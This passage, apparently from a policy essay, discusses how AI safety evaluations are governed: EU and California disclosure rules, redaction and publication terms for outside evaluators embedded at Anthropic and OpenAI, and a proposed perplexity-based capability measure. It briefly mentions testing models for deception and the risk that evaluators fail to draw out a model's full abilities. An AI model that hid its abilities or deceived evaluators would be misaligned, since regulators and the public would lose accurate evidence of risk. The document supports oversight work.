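The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to rigorous, reproducible evaluations and to a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The Code contains no formula for this margin and no procedure for handling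 conflicting results from different evaluators. A developer could use R to justify its margin, but the Code doesn't require it. Much of the supporting evidence goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public.

In the United States, the closest requirements are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. It does not require error bars or a reconciliation of conflicting results, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that quoted a favourable rate and concealed a much worse one might therefore be breaking the law, depending on the facts. A clear duty to disclose comparable results would be easier to enforce.

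### What outside evaluators may see and publish

All of these rules depend on evaluators who can test a model and publish results that its developer dislikes. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access much like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. The six evaluators have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

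Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of the categories. A failure rate would not normally belong to any of them. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

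Redaction can still remove much of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. If the same happened with a safety test, readers might get the failure rate and be able to calculate R, but lack the transcripts needed to find out why R was high.

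OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

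Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Transluce could therefore report an internal model's high failure rate to the committee, but a public compilation could not include it, even if OpenAI's own figure for that model was much lower.

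Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

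Critics told NPR that this fell far short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). They objected that assessors could speak freely only to approved employees and couldn't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

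Timing can also affect a comparison. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Fixing a problem first can protect the public, but the published failure rate may then describe a model that has since changed. If the developer tests the repaired version and finds a lower rate, a large R would reflect the repair, not a measurement error. Each published rate should therefore come with the model version and test date.

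Contracts could support a publication rule by guaranteeing that evaluators can always publish the number of failures, the number of cases and enough detail about the setup for others to judge whether the result is comparable. This guarantee should hold even when evaluators have to withhold transcripts.

### A common measure for all developers

OpenAI has also proposed a measure that every developer could use, though it measures ability, not safety. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz had already welcomed OpenAI's release of figures showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time.

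To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives a model a text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each successive word or part of a word. For N such pieces of text, called tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p).

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

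Even a measure as simple as perplexity needs a careful definition. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities are 16 and 32, although they predicted the passage equally well. Developers would have to agree on the text and on a common unit, such as the average log probability per character.

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on the measure. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

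With a fixed text and unit, two evaluators should get almost exactly the same perplexity for the same model, so R would be useful mainly for catching calculation mistakes. It would not detect whether the model had seen the text in training, because that would lower every evaluator's figure by the same amount. Evaluators could test for this by using newly written texts that no developer had seen. R also would not address Kaplan's objection that perplexity leaves out important abilities.
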